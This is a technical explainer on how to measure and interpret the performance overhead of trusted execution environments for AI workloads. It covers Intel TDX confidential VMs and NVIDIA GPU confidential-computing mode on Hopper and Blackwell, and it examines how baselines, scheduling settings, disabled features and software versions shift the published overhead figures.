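# How to Measure, and How to Judge, the Performance Overhead of Trusted Execution Environments for AI

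## What an overhead figure measures, and how far published figures disagree

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or alter. People use TEEs mainly to run software on machines that belong to someone else, such as a cloud company's servers. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor computes on unencrypted data, which anyone who controls the machine can normally read from memory. In an AI service, this data includes users' prompts, the answers they get, and the model's weights, which may have cost millions of dollars to train. A TEE protects the data during computation. It also supplies attestation, a signed report on the hardware and the software loaded at start-up, which lets a remote customer check the system before sending it anything secret.

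The overhead of a TEE is the relative loss of performance caused by turning on its protection. Calculating it requires two runs, one with protection and one without, and the unprotected configuration is the baseline. The figure depends on what the tester timed and which result the tester used as the denominator. Published figures for AI workloads range from about 1% to more than 40-fold.

Other ways of hiding data from the machine's operator have far higher overhead. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) say that homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting them, takes up to 10,000 times the resources of plain computation. Almost any TEE overhead is small by comparison. But a company that has already chosen a TEE still needs to know whether to buy 3% more GPUs or nearly twice as many.

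### How a confidential VM and a GPU work together

Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program. AI services that run on GPUs depend on a larger unit, the confidential VM. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and several can share one physical server, where a host program called the hypervisor controls them. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts the machine's memory and isolates it from the hypervisor and the rest of the host. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis from IBM Research and Ohio State University, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain that each confidential VM has its own key, and that an encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts data written to private memory and decrypts data read from it.

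GPUs do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, but a confidential VM can't share data with one in the usual way. Devices attached to a computer usually read main memory directly, without involving the CPU. The hardware blocks this for a confidential VM's private memory because the host might control the device. NVIDIA addresses this with a confidential computing mode (CC mode) for its GPUs. CC mode first appeared in 2023 on the H100, which belongs to the Hopper generation, as does the later H200. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, B300 and RTX Pro 6000, also has it.

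CC mode requires a confidential VM. When the GPU starts in this mode, its firmware wipes the GPU's memory and sets up a firewall that blocks the host from most of the control registers and a large protected region of GPU memory. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, then negotiates encryption keys with the GPU, and the VM checks the GPU's attestation report. After that, the VM and the GPU exchange data through a region of shared memory called a bounce buffer. The sender encrypts the data before writing it to the buffer, and the receiver decrypts it after copying it out. The host can also read the buffer, but it should find only ciphertext there (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*).

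The driver and the firmware do this work automatically. When NVIDIA introduced the feature on the H100, it told developers that most existing programs would need no changes. Attestation also adds little running overhead, because it typically happens once, at start-up, and according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) it adds no delay to individual requests. The remaining overhead comes from traffic between the protected parts of the machine.

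### One request and its crossings

Suppose a user sends a question to a language model that a provider runs on several GPUs inside one confidential VM. The question travels over the network into the VM's memory. A serving framework, such as vLLM or SGLang, then splits it into tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes. The framework also queues requests and feeds them to the GPUs.

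The first source of overhead is CPU memory, because data moving between the CPU and private memory pass through the encryption engine. Chrapek and colleagues measured this effect by running Llama 2 models entirely on Intel CPUs. On a single processor, TDX added 3 to 7% overhead compared with an ordinary virtual machine. In a service with GPUs, the CPU does much less of the work, so memory encryption should account for a smaller share of the total time.

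The framework now copies the tokens and some bookkeeping data to the GPU over the PCIe connection that joins the two chips. With CC off, the GPU fetches the data directly. With CC on, a CPU core first encrypts the data, which then pass through the bounce buffer. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured sustained transfers to a B300 at 55.5 gigabytes per second with CC off and 11.3 with CC on. A single prompt is only a few kilobytes, so for our user the lower bandwidth matters less than the fixed time it takes to start each copy. Bandwidth matters a great deal when the server loads a model. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load the 59 GiB of GPT-OSS-120B into a protected B300 with vLLM's default loader.

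Besides data, the CPU sends the GPU orders to run functions, one at a time. Each function is called a kernel (unrelated to the Linux kernel), and each order is a kernel launch. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, count hundreds to thousands of launches in every step of a model's work. With CC on, each launch is sent to the GPU in encrypted form. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that one launch on a B200 took 3.45 microseconds with CC off and 15.7 with CC on. Verma and Drean used a different test program on the B300 and found a similar ratio, with 7.4 microseconds off and 26 on. At a thousand launches per token, these differences add about 12 or 19 milliseconds of launch time per token. Software can avoid most of this added time with a CUDA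 graph, a recorded sequence of GPU commands that the CPU replays with one submission.

Once the data and commands have arrived, the GPU generates the answer in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, in one large computation, and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, called decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. A long answer therefore takes one prefill and hundreds of small decode steps, each with its own copies and commands.

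When a model is too large for one GPU, tensor parallelism can split each of its layers across several GPUs, which must then exchange partial results at every layer over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. In CC mode, Blackwell encrypts this traffic, while Hopper leaves it unencrypted and relies on isolating the whole group of GPUs for one customer. Despite this difference, Verma and Drean found nearly the same fixed delay for small exchanges on both generations, 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. They conclude that most of the delay comes from setting up each exchange in CC mode and little of it from the encryption. Large transfers were slowed less, keeping 89% of their normal bandwidth on Blackwell and 94% on Hopper.

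At the end of every decode step, the GPU sends the chosen token, which is tiny, back to the CPU, again through the bounce buffer. Normally the framework queues this copy and prepares the next step while the copy finishes in the background. With CC on, the same call can block the framework until the copy is done, leaving the GPU briefly idle after every token.

### Why the arithmetic itself is almost unaffected

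The GPU computes on unencrypted data. Its main memory sits in the same chip package as its processor, and NVIDIA's threat model (the attacks the design is meant to stop) excludes an attacker who opens the package and probes the connections inside. A firewall against outside access is therefore enough, and data moving between memory and processor does not need to be encrypted.

Yin and Wang's measurements on the B300 support this for arithmetic. A large matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, reached 99.8% of its unprotected speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that the GPU ran without involving the CPU took 7,037.80 milliseconds with CC on and 7,029.49 with CC off, about 0.1% longer with CC on. Their memory access test reached only 91.2%, a larger slowdown than the account above would predict, though Yin and Wang note that their headline numbers come from single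 runs, which are better evidence for large effects than for small ones.

Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Blackwell would encrypt the GPU's own memory, and they expected this to add noticeable overhead. They could not yet rent a Blackwell GPU in CC mode. Yin and Wang, and separately Verma and Drean, tested such GPUs a year later and describe the memory as unencrypted. Arithmetic runs at nearly the same speed with CC mode on or off, which fits their description better.

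### What testers time

A user notices two delays. Time to first token (TTFT) is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token, largely due to queueing and prefill. Time per output token (TPOT), sometimes reported as inter-token latency, is the average interval between later tokens and reflects decode. The operator cares more about throughput, the number of tokens or requests completed per second. All three depend on concurrency, the number of requests being served at once, because a GPU that handles many requests together does more arithmetic for each command it receives.

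One test can therefore yield several correct overhead figures, and the same study can be cited for a low overhead or a high one. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on one H100. CC mode lowered tokens per second by 6.9% when requests ran one at a time, and lowered requests per second by 3.2% when the GPU ran as many in parallel as it could handle. TTFT rose by 19%.

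Some overhead figures come from microbenchmarks, which test one operation in isolation, like the copies and launches measured above. An end-to-end benchmark instead tests a whole service or training run as its user would experience it. We can infer little about how much a chatbot will slow down from a fourfold slowdown in launches alone. The figures below all come from end-to-end tests, with one partial exception.

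### The published figures

The exception is a study of training, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It examines a common arrangement in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model, works on its own share of the data, and exchanges corrections to the weights with the other GPUs in each training iteration. NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported this in CC mode, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own code to encrypt data sent between GPUs and timed the training with that.

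Two other groups each used a single H100. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) switched theirs among three models, loading each into GPU memory when its requests came up. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, rented theirs from Google Cloud and kept one model loaded throughout each test. Most of the remaining figures come from companies in the field: Phala (Zhu and colleagues in part, and Yin and Wang), Tinfoil (Verma and Drean), Confidential.ai (Asad and Grunseid) and NVIDIA.

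The table gives results as published. The percentages do not all have the same denominator, so small differences between rows are not meaningful.

| Source | Date | Hardware | Workload | Metric | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (history) | 2024 | One H100 or H200 | Answering prompts with three models | Throughput; TTFT | Under 7% loss for most typical queries; TTFT up to about 25% longer |
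| Lee and colleagues | January 2025 | Four GPUs, protection between them emulated | Training six models | Time per iteration | 8.68-fold on average, 41.6-fold for GPT-2 XL |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | May 2025 | One H100 | Three models swapped in and out | Latency; throughput | Without CC, latency 20–30% lower and throughput 45–70% higher |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 2025 | One H100 | Llama 2 7B, various loads | Throughput | 4–8% loss |
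| Yin and Wang | May 2026 | B300 | Serving several models with vLLM | Throughput | 13–27% loss |
| Verma and Drean | June 2026 | B300 and H200, one to eight GPUs | Serving; training | TPOT; training throughput | TPOT from 1% to over 100% longer; training loss 18–32% |
| Asad and Grunseid | June 2026 | B200, one to eight GPUs | Serving; training | Throughput | 1–3% loss when tuned, 30–40% on stock software; training 10–13% |
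| Wang and colleagues | July 2026 | One H100 | Two models at a fixed request rate | TTFT; throughput | TTFT 21.8% and 27.8% longer; throughput gap 17.7% and 21.1% |
| NVIDIA | 2026 | B300 | Qwen 3.5 397B with SGLang | Throughput | "98% of performance" in the headline; losses of 1.0–7.5% in the detailed results |

The figure in the first row is out of date. Zhu and colleagues measured it with a 2024 version of vLLM on the first GPUs to have CC mode, but people still cite it as if it described TEEs in general. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a paper on private computing with language models, puts the overhead of running inside a TEE at less than 7%, based on earlier benchmarks, and doesn't give the GPU, model or metric. This does little harm in that paper, which compares TEEs with cryptographic methods that need minutes to produce one token. But a reader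 who used the same 7% to budget for a B300 server could be badly wrong.

At the other end, the 41.6-fold slowdown comes from one model under default settings and is far from typical of CC mode. The same model on the same four GPUs ran only 3.03 times slower than its baseline after Lee and colleagues enlarged the batches in which the GPUs exchanged data. With eight GPUs and the default settings, the emulation gave an 81.8-fold slowdown.

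Without these two rows, the others still disagree. On a single H100, Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8%, while Wang and colleagues found gaps of around 20% and Martínez Ibarra and colleagues found gaps of 45% and more. The range is even wider on the B300. NVIDIA's worst loss there was 7.5%, but Verma and Drean, using the same driver version, saw TPOT more than double when eight GPUs served a single short request.

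Hardware accounts for some of the disagreement. Yin and Wang lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300 with the same model and load, although they had to use a newer build of vLLM on the B300. Software can matter more. Asad and Grunseid report a penalty of 35 to 39% for one GPU running SGLang as shipped, and under 1% after changes to its configuration and code. When two published figures disagree, it is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from the hardware and how much from the way the testers ran the test.

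## Choosing the baseline

For the unprotected run on an AI server with a protected GPU, a tester can remove several layers: the GPU's CC mode, the encryption of CPU memory, and the virtual machine itself. The tester must also choose software settings for each run, or arm, of the comparison. In one experiment below, changing only these settings raises the overhead from 1.2% to 21.5%.

### The machine that remains

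| Baseline | What the overhead then includes | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal, with no virtual machine | Virtualization and all protection | What would a company lose by moving a service from its own server into a confidential VM? |
| Ordinary VM, for a service that runs only on CPUs | CPU memory encryption and isolation | What does the CPU's protection cost someone who already uses VMs? |
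| Confidential VM with CC off on the GPU | GPU protection only | How much of a slowdown comes from CC mode? |
| Full stack off: an ordinary VM with CC off on the GPU | CPU and GPU protection | What does a cloud customer lose by switching to the confidential version of a service? |

Most buyers of GPU capacity need the full-stack baseline, because they can't use CC mode without a confidential VM. Asad and Grunseid used it in a tightly controlled comparison. They ran both arms on one physical host with the same disks and GPUs, and changed only the GPU's CC setting and whether the VM started as a TDX guest. Verma and Drean also switched the whole stack. For the GPU part of their study, Chrapek and colleagues rented a confidential and an ordinary type of Azure machine. They had no access to bare metal, so the 4 to 8% loss they report excludes virtualization overhead.

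Other descriptions are less clear. Zhu and colleagues describe enabling and disabling TEE mode on the GPUs, and NVIDIA describes its B300 baseline as "Confidential Computing Off" on an Intel TDX platform. It is unclear from either description whether TDX was also off in the baseline. Yin and Wang specify an ordinary VM for their H200 baseline, but for the B300 they say only that both configurations used the same guest image.

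A confidential VM with an unprotected GPU is mainly useful as a baseline for diagnosis. Data still pass through shared memory, but without encryption. The CPU's protection is on in both configurations, so the comparison leaves out its overhead, which can be large for some kinds of work. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2025) compared confidential VMs from AMD and Intel with standard ones. Booting could take more than twice as long, the first allocation of memory took up to 92% longer, and heavy network traffic lost up to 60% of its speed. The worst slowdown, 431%, came from a scientific benchmark whose virtual processors repeatedly switched between idle and active. A GPU service does little of this in steady operation, but it does have to boot, load models and use a network.

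The baseline and confidential tests often can't run at the same time on one server. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software require every GPU on a host to be in CC mode, so a tester with only one server has to run the tests in turn. Using two servers saves time, but any performance difference between them becomes part of the measured overhead.

### Virtualization, memory pages and processor placement

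Chrapek and colleagues separated these layers in their CPU tests by running the same model on bare metal, in an ordinary VM, in a TDX VM and in SGX. The model was Llama 2 7B on a single 32-core Intel processor, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128. The ordinary VM added 1.82 to 5.38% overhead over bare metal, depending on the number format and on whether they measured throughput or delay. TDX added 3.02 to 7.01% relative to that VM. The total overhead of TDX relative to bare metal was 5.51 to 10.68%.

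SGX, which needs no virtual machine, added 4.80 to 6.15% overhead against bare metal. TDX added a similar 3 to 7% against an ordinary virtual machine, so the security features themselves have about the same overhead. Against bare metal, TDX has higher overhead than SGX because its figure also includes the virtual machine's overhead.

Page size complicates the use of an ordinary VM as the baseline. An operating system allocates memory in blocks called pages, and the processor keeps a small cache of their locations. Larger pages let that cache cover more memory, which saves lookups. Linux can reserve 1 GB pages, but Chrapek and colleagues found that TDX used 2 MB pages even when 1 GB pages were reserved. In their tests on two processors, an ordinary VM was 3.19 to 5.20% slower with 2 MB pages than with 1 GB pages. TDX's measured overhead includes this loss if the baseline uses 1 GB pages, as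 a careful operator would arrange, but not if the baseline uses 2 MB pages to match TDX.

Memory placement had a larger effect. In a server with two processors, each has its own memory and reaches the other's more slowly, an arrangement called non-uniform memory access (NUMA). Programs run faster when their data is near the processor using it. When Chrapek and colleagues spread the model over both processors, TDX's overhead rose to 12.11–23.81%. The link between the processors encrypts all traffic, and the TDX driver did not follow instructions about where to place memory. The effect of placement was clearest with Llama 2 70B, which needed the memory of both processors. TDX was slower than an ordinary VM with correct placement, but faster than one with no placement instructions. The same TDX run could therefore show an overhead or a speedup, depending on how the tester had set up the ordinary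 VM.

These tests used no GPU, but large GPU servers usually have two processors as well. The VM in NVIDIA's B300 test had 256 virtual CPUs and two NUMA zones, and NVIDIA asks readers to follow a guide for pinning virtual CPUs to physical ones. If a tester follows such a guide in only one arm of the comparison, the resulting difference in performance will look like an effect of protection.

Some of the largest percentages in Chrapek and colleagues' study come from comparing systems that differ in more than protection. To show the value of AMX, Intel's built-in unit for matrix arithmetic, they compared systems without it to an ordinary VM that had it. With 8-bit integers, the latency overhead reached 1,700% because a software library had no suitable 8-bit code for processors working without AMX. Memory encryption did not cause this slowdown, so the figure does not measure the overhead of TDX.

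### One experiment, three overheads

Software settings create the same difficulty on GPUs. By default, vLLM uses asynchronous scheduling, which relies on copying tokens in the background, and CC mode disrupts this copying. With synchronous scheduling, vLLM waits for each token to reach the CPU before preparing the next decode step. Yin and Wang ran Qwen3.6-27B on one B300 with 128 concurrent requests, testing both scheduling modes with CC mode on and off.

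| | Asynchronous (default) | Synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| CC off | 4,522 tokens/s; TPOT 23.64 ms | 4,153 tokens/s; TPOT 26.56 ms |
| CC on | 3,550 tokens/s; TPOT 31.10 ms | 4,104 tokens/s; TPOT 26.92 ms |

With the default asynchronous scheduling in both arms, CC mode reduces throughput by 21.5% (1 − 3,550/4,522). With synchronous scheduling in both, it reduces throughput by 1.2% (1 − 4,104/4,153). If each arm uses its faster setting, asynchronous with CC off and synchronous with CC on, the reduction is 9.2% (1 − 4,104/4,522).

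Yin and Wang regard the 1.2% as the real overhead of protection under a suitable schedule. They attribute the rest of the 9.2% to synchronous scheduling, which slows the unprotected server too. Their account of the mechanism is fair, but an operator has no reason to accept that slowdown with CC off, and can't avoid it with CC on by switching back to the default. For a company deciding whether to protect its service, the relevant loss is therefore 9.2%, or 21.5% if it turns CC on without changing the settings.

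With CC off, the same model on an H200 generated 3,497 tokens per second with asynchronous scheduling, the default, and 3,174 with synchronous scheduling. With CC on, it generated 3,106 and 3,133. The overhead is therefore 11.2% if both runs use the default, 1.3% if both use synchronous scheduling, and 10.4% if each uses its faster setting. On the H200, CC mode cancelled the benefit of asynchronous scheduling, so switching to synchronous scheduling with CC on recovered almost nothing, whereas on the B300 the asynchronous default had become harmful.

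The 9.2% is also uncertain, because all these numbers come from single runs. Yin and Wang report a second sweep on the B300 at the same concurrency, with 4,653 tokens per second for the unprotected default, 3,629 for the protected default and 3,856 for protected synchronous scheduling. Comparing the defaults gives an overhead of 22.0%, close to the first result, but comparing the faster setting with and without protection gives 17.1%, nearly twice the earlier 9.2%. At 512 concurrent requests, synchronous scheduling no longer helped the protected server. The overhead there was 16.5% for both the default pair and the best pair, against 4.2% for the synchronous pair.

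The gap between the methods also depends on the model and workload. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only part of its weights for each token, Yin and Wang put the overhead at about 25% with default settings and about 5% with synchronous scheduling in both arms. Their throughput figures give an overhead of 18.7% when each arm uses its faster setting. In another test, where the server repeatedly fetched saved work on earlier prompts from CPU memory, synchronous scheduling cut the protected TTFT from 935 to 413 milliseconds. The unprotected default took 405 milliseconds, so here a single flag removed nearly all the overhead by any reasonable comparison.

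### Identical settings or the best settings

The argument for identical settings is that only the protection changes, so the cause of any difference is clear. Another tester can also repeat the comparison without guessing how much tuning the first one did. If the identical settings are the defaults, the result also describes a realistic case, in which a customer moves an existing service into a confidential VM and changes nothing else.

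But the choice of shared settings can favor one arm. Developers mostly tuned the defaults on unprotected GPUs. Using synchronous scheduling for both arms instead makes the comparison equal by slowing the baseline. Copying data to the GPU involves a similar choice. Programmers normally use pinned memory, which the operating system does not move, because a GPU can fetch from it quickly. Verma and Drean measured 55.7 gigabytes per second from pinned memory on a B300 with CC off, and only 4 to 11 with CC on. Ordinary memory gave 19.2 with CC off and 15.0 with CC on. Using ordinary memory in both arms therefore implies a loss of 22%, but no performance engineer would use that baseline. The loss is 80% or more with pinned memory in both arms, and 73% with the faster kind of memory in each.

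Giving each arm its best settings avoids this, and it matches a buyer's choice between a well-run protected service and a well-run ordinary one. Its weakness is that testers can show only that a setting beat the others they tried, not that it is the best. A tester may have spent weeks repairing the protected arm but only an afternoon on the ordinary one.

Measurements by Asad and Grunseid show how optimizing only one arm could distort a comparison. They extended CUDA graphs to the prefill phase for Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. At 16 concurrent requests, this reduced TTFT from 1,114 to 380 milliseconds with CC on and from 1,058 to 355 milliseconds with CC off, leaving the protected server 7% slower. Had they made the change only in the protected arm, protection would have appeared to cut TTFT by 64%, from 1,058 to 380 milliseconds.

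With some models, testers don't have to choose between baselines. Nemotron's design prevents SGLang from overlapping one step with the next, with or without protection, so there is no faster unprotected setting that a tester could leave out. Asad and Grunseid found a throughput loss of 1.7 to 2.8% for Nemotron. They warn against applying this figure to standard models, because overlap works for those models with CC off, and turning CC on causes a far larger loss on unmodified software.

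A tester who can do four runs should publish all four, as Yin and Wang did. If the tester can report only two figures, the most useful are the default pair and the best pair, provided that the tester tried the same list of settings in each arm and publishes that list. Using synchronous scheduling in both arms helps to locate the cause of a slowdown, but the result is a poor basis for a budget.

### Features that protection removes

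Some features work only with CC off, so using the same configuration in both arms slows the CC-off arm. The main example for large models is multicast in NVSwitch, the chip that connects the GPUs over NVLink. Under tensor parallelism, the GPUs must sum their partial results at every layer. Without multicast, they exchange those results and compute the sum themselves. With multicast, the switch adds the results as they pass through and sends the sum to every GPU, which saves bandwidth and GPU time.

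The switch has to read numbers to add them. On Blackwell, NVIDIA's security design treats the switch as untrusted and encrypts the traffic, so CC mode disables multicast and the GPUs go back to exchanging data directly. Verma and Drean contrast this with Hopper, where the switch belongs to the trusted group, and give the loss of multicast as one reason for Blackwell's higher overhead with several GPUs. The contrast may be weaker than they suppose, because NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580 (2025) list the functions that create and use multicast groups as unsupported in Hopper's protected multi-GPU mode too. Verma and Drean tested a later driver, which may behave differently.

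The same release notes rule out GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card write straight into GPU memory. This matters when a model spans several servers. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential GPU machines, where all data had to pass through the CPU, compared with 40 gigabytes per second between ordinary ones. If a tester turned GPUDirect off in the baseline to make the two setups match, the reported overhead would be small even though the confidential system had lost more than nine tenths of its network speed.

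A baseline meant for operators should keep every feature an ordinary server would use. Turning one off is reasonable when the aim is to isolate the overhead of encryption, but the result should be labeled accordingly.

Such a difference can also be unintentional. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanges between GPUs, turns on addition in the switch by default wherever the system supports it, according to NVIDIA's guide, so two arms with the same launch command can run different code. SGLang has a separate option for the feature, which is off by default. A tester therefore has to check what each arm did as well as its launch command.

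The baseline in NVIDIA's B300 test is harder to judge. The workload parameters include the line "Baseline: Without –enable-symm-mem". In SGLang, this flag turns on symmetric memory in NCCL and is off by default. Symmetric memory puts a buffer at the same virtual address on every GPU, which allows faster exchanges. When NVIDIA introduced the feature, it reported up to nine times less delay for small messages. According to NVIDIA's description of NCCL 2.28, GPUs can communicate either by reading and writing one another's memory directly or by using the switch's multicast hardware, so the flag is not simply another name for multicast.

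The line therefore means that the baseline ran without an optional speedup, which is also off by default in SGLang. It is uncertain whether the protected arm ran without it too. NVIDIA says that it held all other variables constant, which suggests that both arms did. But elsewhere in the same description, "baseline" means the arm with CC off, and NVIDIA doesn't give the two launch commands, which would show whether each arm used the flag. The flag was probably off in both. In that case the published losses compare two servers with the default setting for this flag, and they don't show how much an unprotected server would have gained from turning it on. If it would have gained more than a protected one, the loss between the best configurations would be larger than NVIDIA's figures. The size of that difference can't be calculated from the ninefold improvement, because that figure describes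 single exchanges and generating a token also requires a great deal of arithmetic.

### How a slow baseline makes overhead look small

A slow baseline can mislead even if it uses the right machine and matching settings. Zhu and colleagues tested three models on an H100, one request at a time. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, ran 0.13% faster with protection on than off. They concluded that overhead shrinks as models grow and becomes negligible for the largest.

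The overhead looks different as time per token, calculated here from their throughput because the units of their published token delays are doubtful. Llama 3.1 8B took 7.56 milliseconds per token with CC off and 8.11 with CC on, so protection added about 0.56 milliseconds. It added 0.69 milliseconds to the 14.33 that the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 took with CC off. The 70B model took 403 milliseconds per token with CC off. An added 0.69 milliseconds would be 0.17% of that, which this test evidently couldn't detect, since it measured the 70B model as faster with CC on.

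Most of those 403 milliseconds were avoidable. To produce one token, the GPU has to read all the weights once. Zhu and colleagues compressed the weights to 4 bits each, about 35 GB in total, so that the model would fit on one GPU. The H100's memory can deliver 3.9 terabytes per second, so reading the weights should take about 9 milliseconds. The rest of the time probably went largely into unpacking the compressed weights with the software available in 2024.

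A better-optimized server might produce a token every 33 milliseconds, or 30 per second. If protection still adds 0.69 milliseconds, throughput falls by 2.0%, about twelve times the loss at the slower speed.

Even that may be too low, because the added time may grow with the size of the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and the Phi-3 model has 40, and on the H100 the added time for both is about 17 microseconds per layer, as we would expect if the CPU sends a separate batch of commands for each layer. At that rate, the 70B model's 80 layers would add about 1.4 milliseconds. The figure could be higher still, since in Zhu and colleagues' H200 results the 70B model took 239.5 milliseconds per token with CC off and 245.1 with CC on, a difference of 5.6.

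| Assumed added time per token | Where it comes from | Throughput loss at 403 ms | Throughput loss at 33 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 ms | Measured for the 14B model on the H100 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 1.4 ms | 17 microseconds for each of 80 layers | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| 5.6 ms | Measured for the 70B model on the H200 | 1.4% | 14.5% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. Some of the 5.6 milliseconds may be noise, and some may come from extra weight-unpacking commands that a faster server would not send. Verma and Drean also found a smaller throughput loss for a larger model, with 8% for Llama 3.1 8B on one H200 and 1% for Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models therefore plausibly lose less, but the near-zero figure from the H100 is weak evidence of how much less.

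The two GPUs in Zhu and colleagues' study also make a poor comparison with each other. With CC off, Llama 3.1 8B ran at almost the same speed on both, 132.4 tokens per second on the H100 and 132.8 on the H200, yet protection added 0.56 milliseconds per token on one and 0.73 on the other. A faster GPU can't explain this, since the baselines were nearly equal. The host machines differed, with 314 GB of memory in the H100's host and 128 GB in the H200's. The CPU encrypts the data and sends the commands, so attributing the difference to the GPU would require the same processor in both hosts.

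A slow baseline lowers the percentage overhead only if the extra time goes to work that protection doesn't slow, such as arithmetic on the GPU. When Asad and Grunseid turned off CUDA graphs for a 9-billion-parameter model, unprotected throughput dropped from 1,772 to 246 tokens per second, but the loss from CC mode rose from 33% to 48%, because the CPU now had to send every command separately. Readers can often spot either kind of slow baseline from the unprotected speed alone. If a server handling one request at a time takes many times longer per token than it would need to read the weights from memory, the percentage is a poor guide to the overhead on a well-tuned server.

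## Fixing and recording driver, firmware and framework versions

An overhead figure applies only to the software versions used to measure it. NVIDIA, Verma and Drean, and Asad and Grunseid all used the same GPU driver, yet their results range from a loss of about 1% to a TPOT more than twice as high. Part of that range comes from differences in models and loads, and much of the rest comes from differences in other software layers.

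| Layer | Its job in a protected server | How a new version can change the overhead |
|---|---|---|
| CPU microcode, and the TDX module or SEV firmware | Isolates the confidential VM | Adds or removes work when the processor enters or leaves the VM |
| Host and guest kernels | Manage memory and processors | Changes page sizes and memory placement |
| GPU firmware and driver | Set up CC mode and carry every command and copy | Changes the time per command, or which modes and features work |
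| Cryptographic library (OpenSSL) | Encrypts data on the CPU before it enters the bounce buffer | Uses faster or slower processor instructions |
| Communication library (NCCL) | Exchanges data between GPUs | Changes the method of exchange |
| Serving framework | Schedules requests, copies and launches | Changes how often the server waits for a protected copy |

Microcode is low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions, and the manufacturer can update it. The TDX module is Intel's software for managing confidential VMs, while AMD does much of this work in firmware on a separate security processor. A security fix in any of these could slow down protected code but not ordinary code, and a tester would measure the difference as TEE overhead. None of the four Blackwell inference studies changed one of these layers while keeping the others fixed, so we can't estimate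 the effect from their results.

Chrapek and colleagues measured an overhead of almost 24% on two processors. A later kernel could lower that overhead if its TDX driver followed memory-placement instructions.

The best-documented effects come from the serving framework, and they begin with a very small copy.

### How a tiny copy blocks the server

At the end of each decode step, the framework has to read back the new token that the GPU has chosen for each request. These tokens take up about 512 bytes for 128 requests, according to Yin and Wang.

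With CC off, the framework's scheduler (the main thread, which plans each step) requests an asynchronous copy of the new tokens. The driver queues the copy and the call returns at once. The new tokens are already in GPU memory, so the scheduler can prepare and launch the next step while the GPU finishes the current one. The scheduler reads the copied tokens later, when it has to send them to users or check whether an answer has ended.

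With CC on, the same code runs like this:

1. The scheduler requests the copy as before.
2. The GPU finishes the current step. It can't write to the VM's private memory, so it encrypts the tokens and puts them in the bounce buffer.
3. The CPU decrypts the tokens into private memory, and only then does the call return.
4. The scheduler, which has been waiting all this time, prepares and launches the next step. Until the launch arrives, the GPU has nothing to do.

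The program receives no error. Yin and Wang confirmed this with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, where a copy marked as non-blocking held up the calling thread for the entire transfer. Decrypting a few tokens takes very little work. Verma and Drean explain that the slowdown comes from making the scheduler wait in the busiest part of the decode loop.

The fix is to have a second thread, called a worker, request the copy, so that the call blocks only the worker. Meanwhile, the scheduler prepares and launches the next step, and collects the tokens from the worker when it needs them. This works even in Python, which normally runs only one thread at a time, because a thread waiting inside a CUDA call lets the others run. A worker thread keeps most of the overlap between steps, which is lost with the other fix, synchronous scheduling, because the scheduler waits for the copy.

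### How much the repair recovers

Asad and Grunseid measured the problem on one B200 with SGLang 0.5.13 as shipped. They served Qwen3-8B, a small model, with 16-bit weights.

| Concurrent requests | CC off, tokens/s | CC on, tokens/s | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% |
| 32 | 6,931 | 4,534 | 34.6% |
| 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |

At 64 requests, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57% and power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts. Extra work would keep the GPU busy, so these drops are consistent with the GPU waiting during part of each step.

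They then tested a branch of SGLang with patches for CC mode, including the worker thread. With 1 to 32 concurrent requests, the protected server's throughput ranged from 0.6% below the unprotected server's to 0.2% above it. Their claim that the overhead falls from 35–39% to under 1% comes from these results.

The claim compares two different models. The patched test used Qwen2.5-72B, which is nine times larger than Qwen3-8B, with its weights compressed to about 4 bits each. The wait adds a roughly fixed time to each step, so it slows a larger model by a smaller proportion. For Qwen3-8B at 64 requests, CC mode raised TPOT from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds, an increase of 2.80. If a larger model took 20 milliseconds per token, the same increase would lower its decode throughput by about 12% without any patch. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change of model. The paper doesn't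 include a run of the 72B model with CC on and unpatched SGLang, which would show how much.

The "under 1%" figure also applies to only one request size, 1,024 input tokens and 256 output tokens. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%, with 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers.

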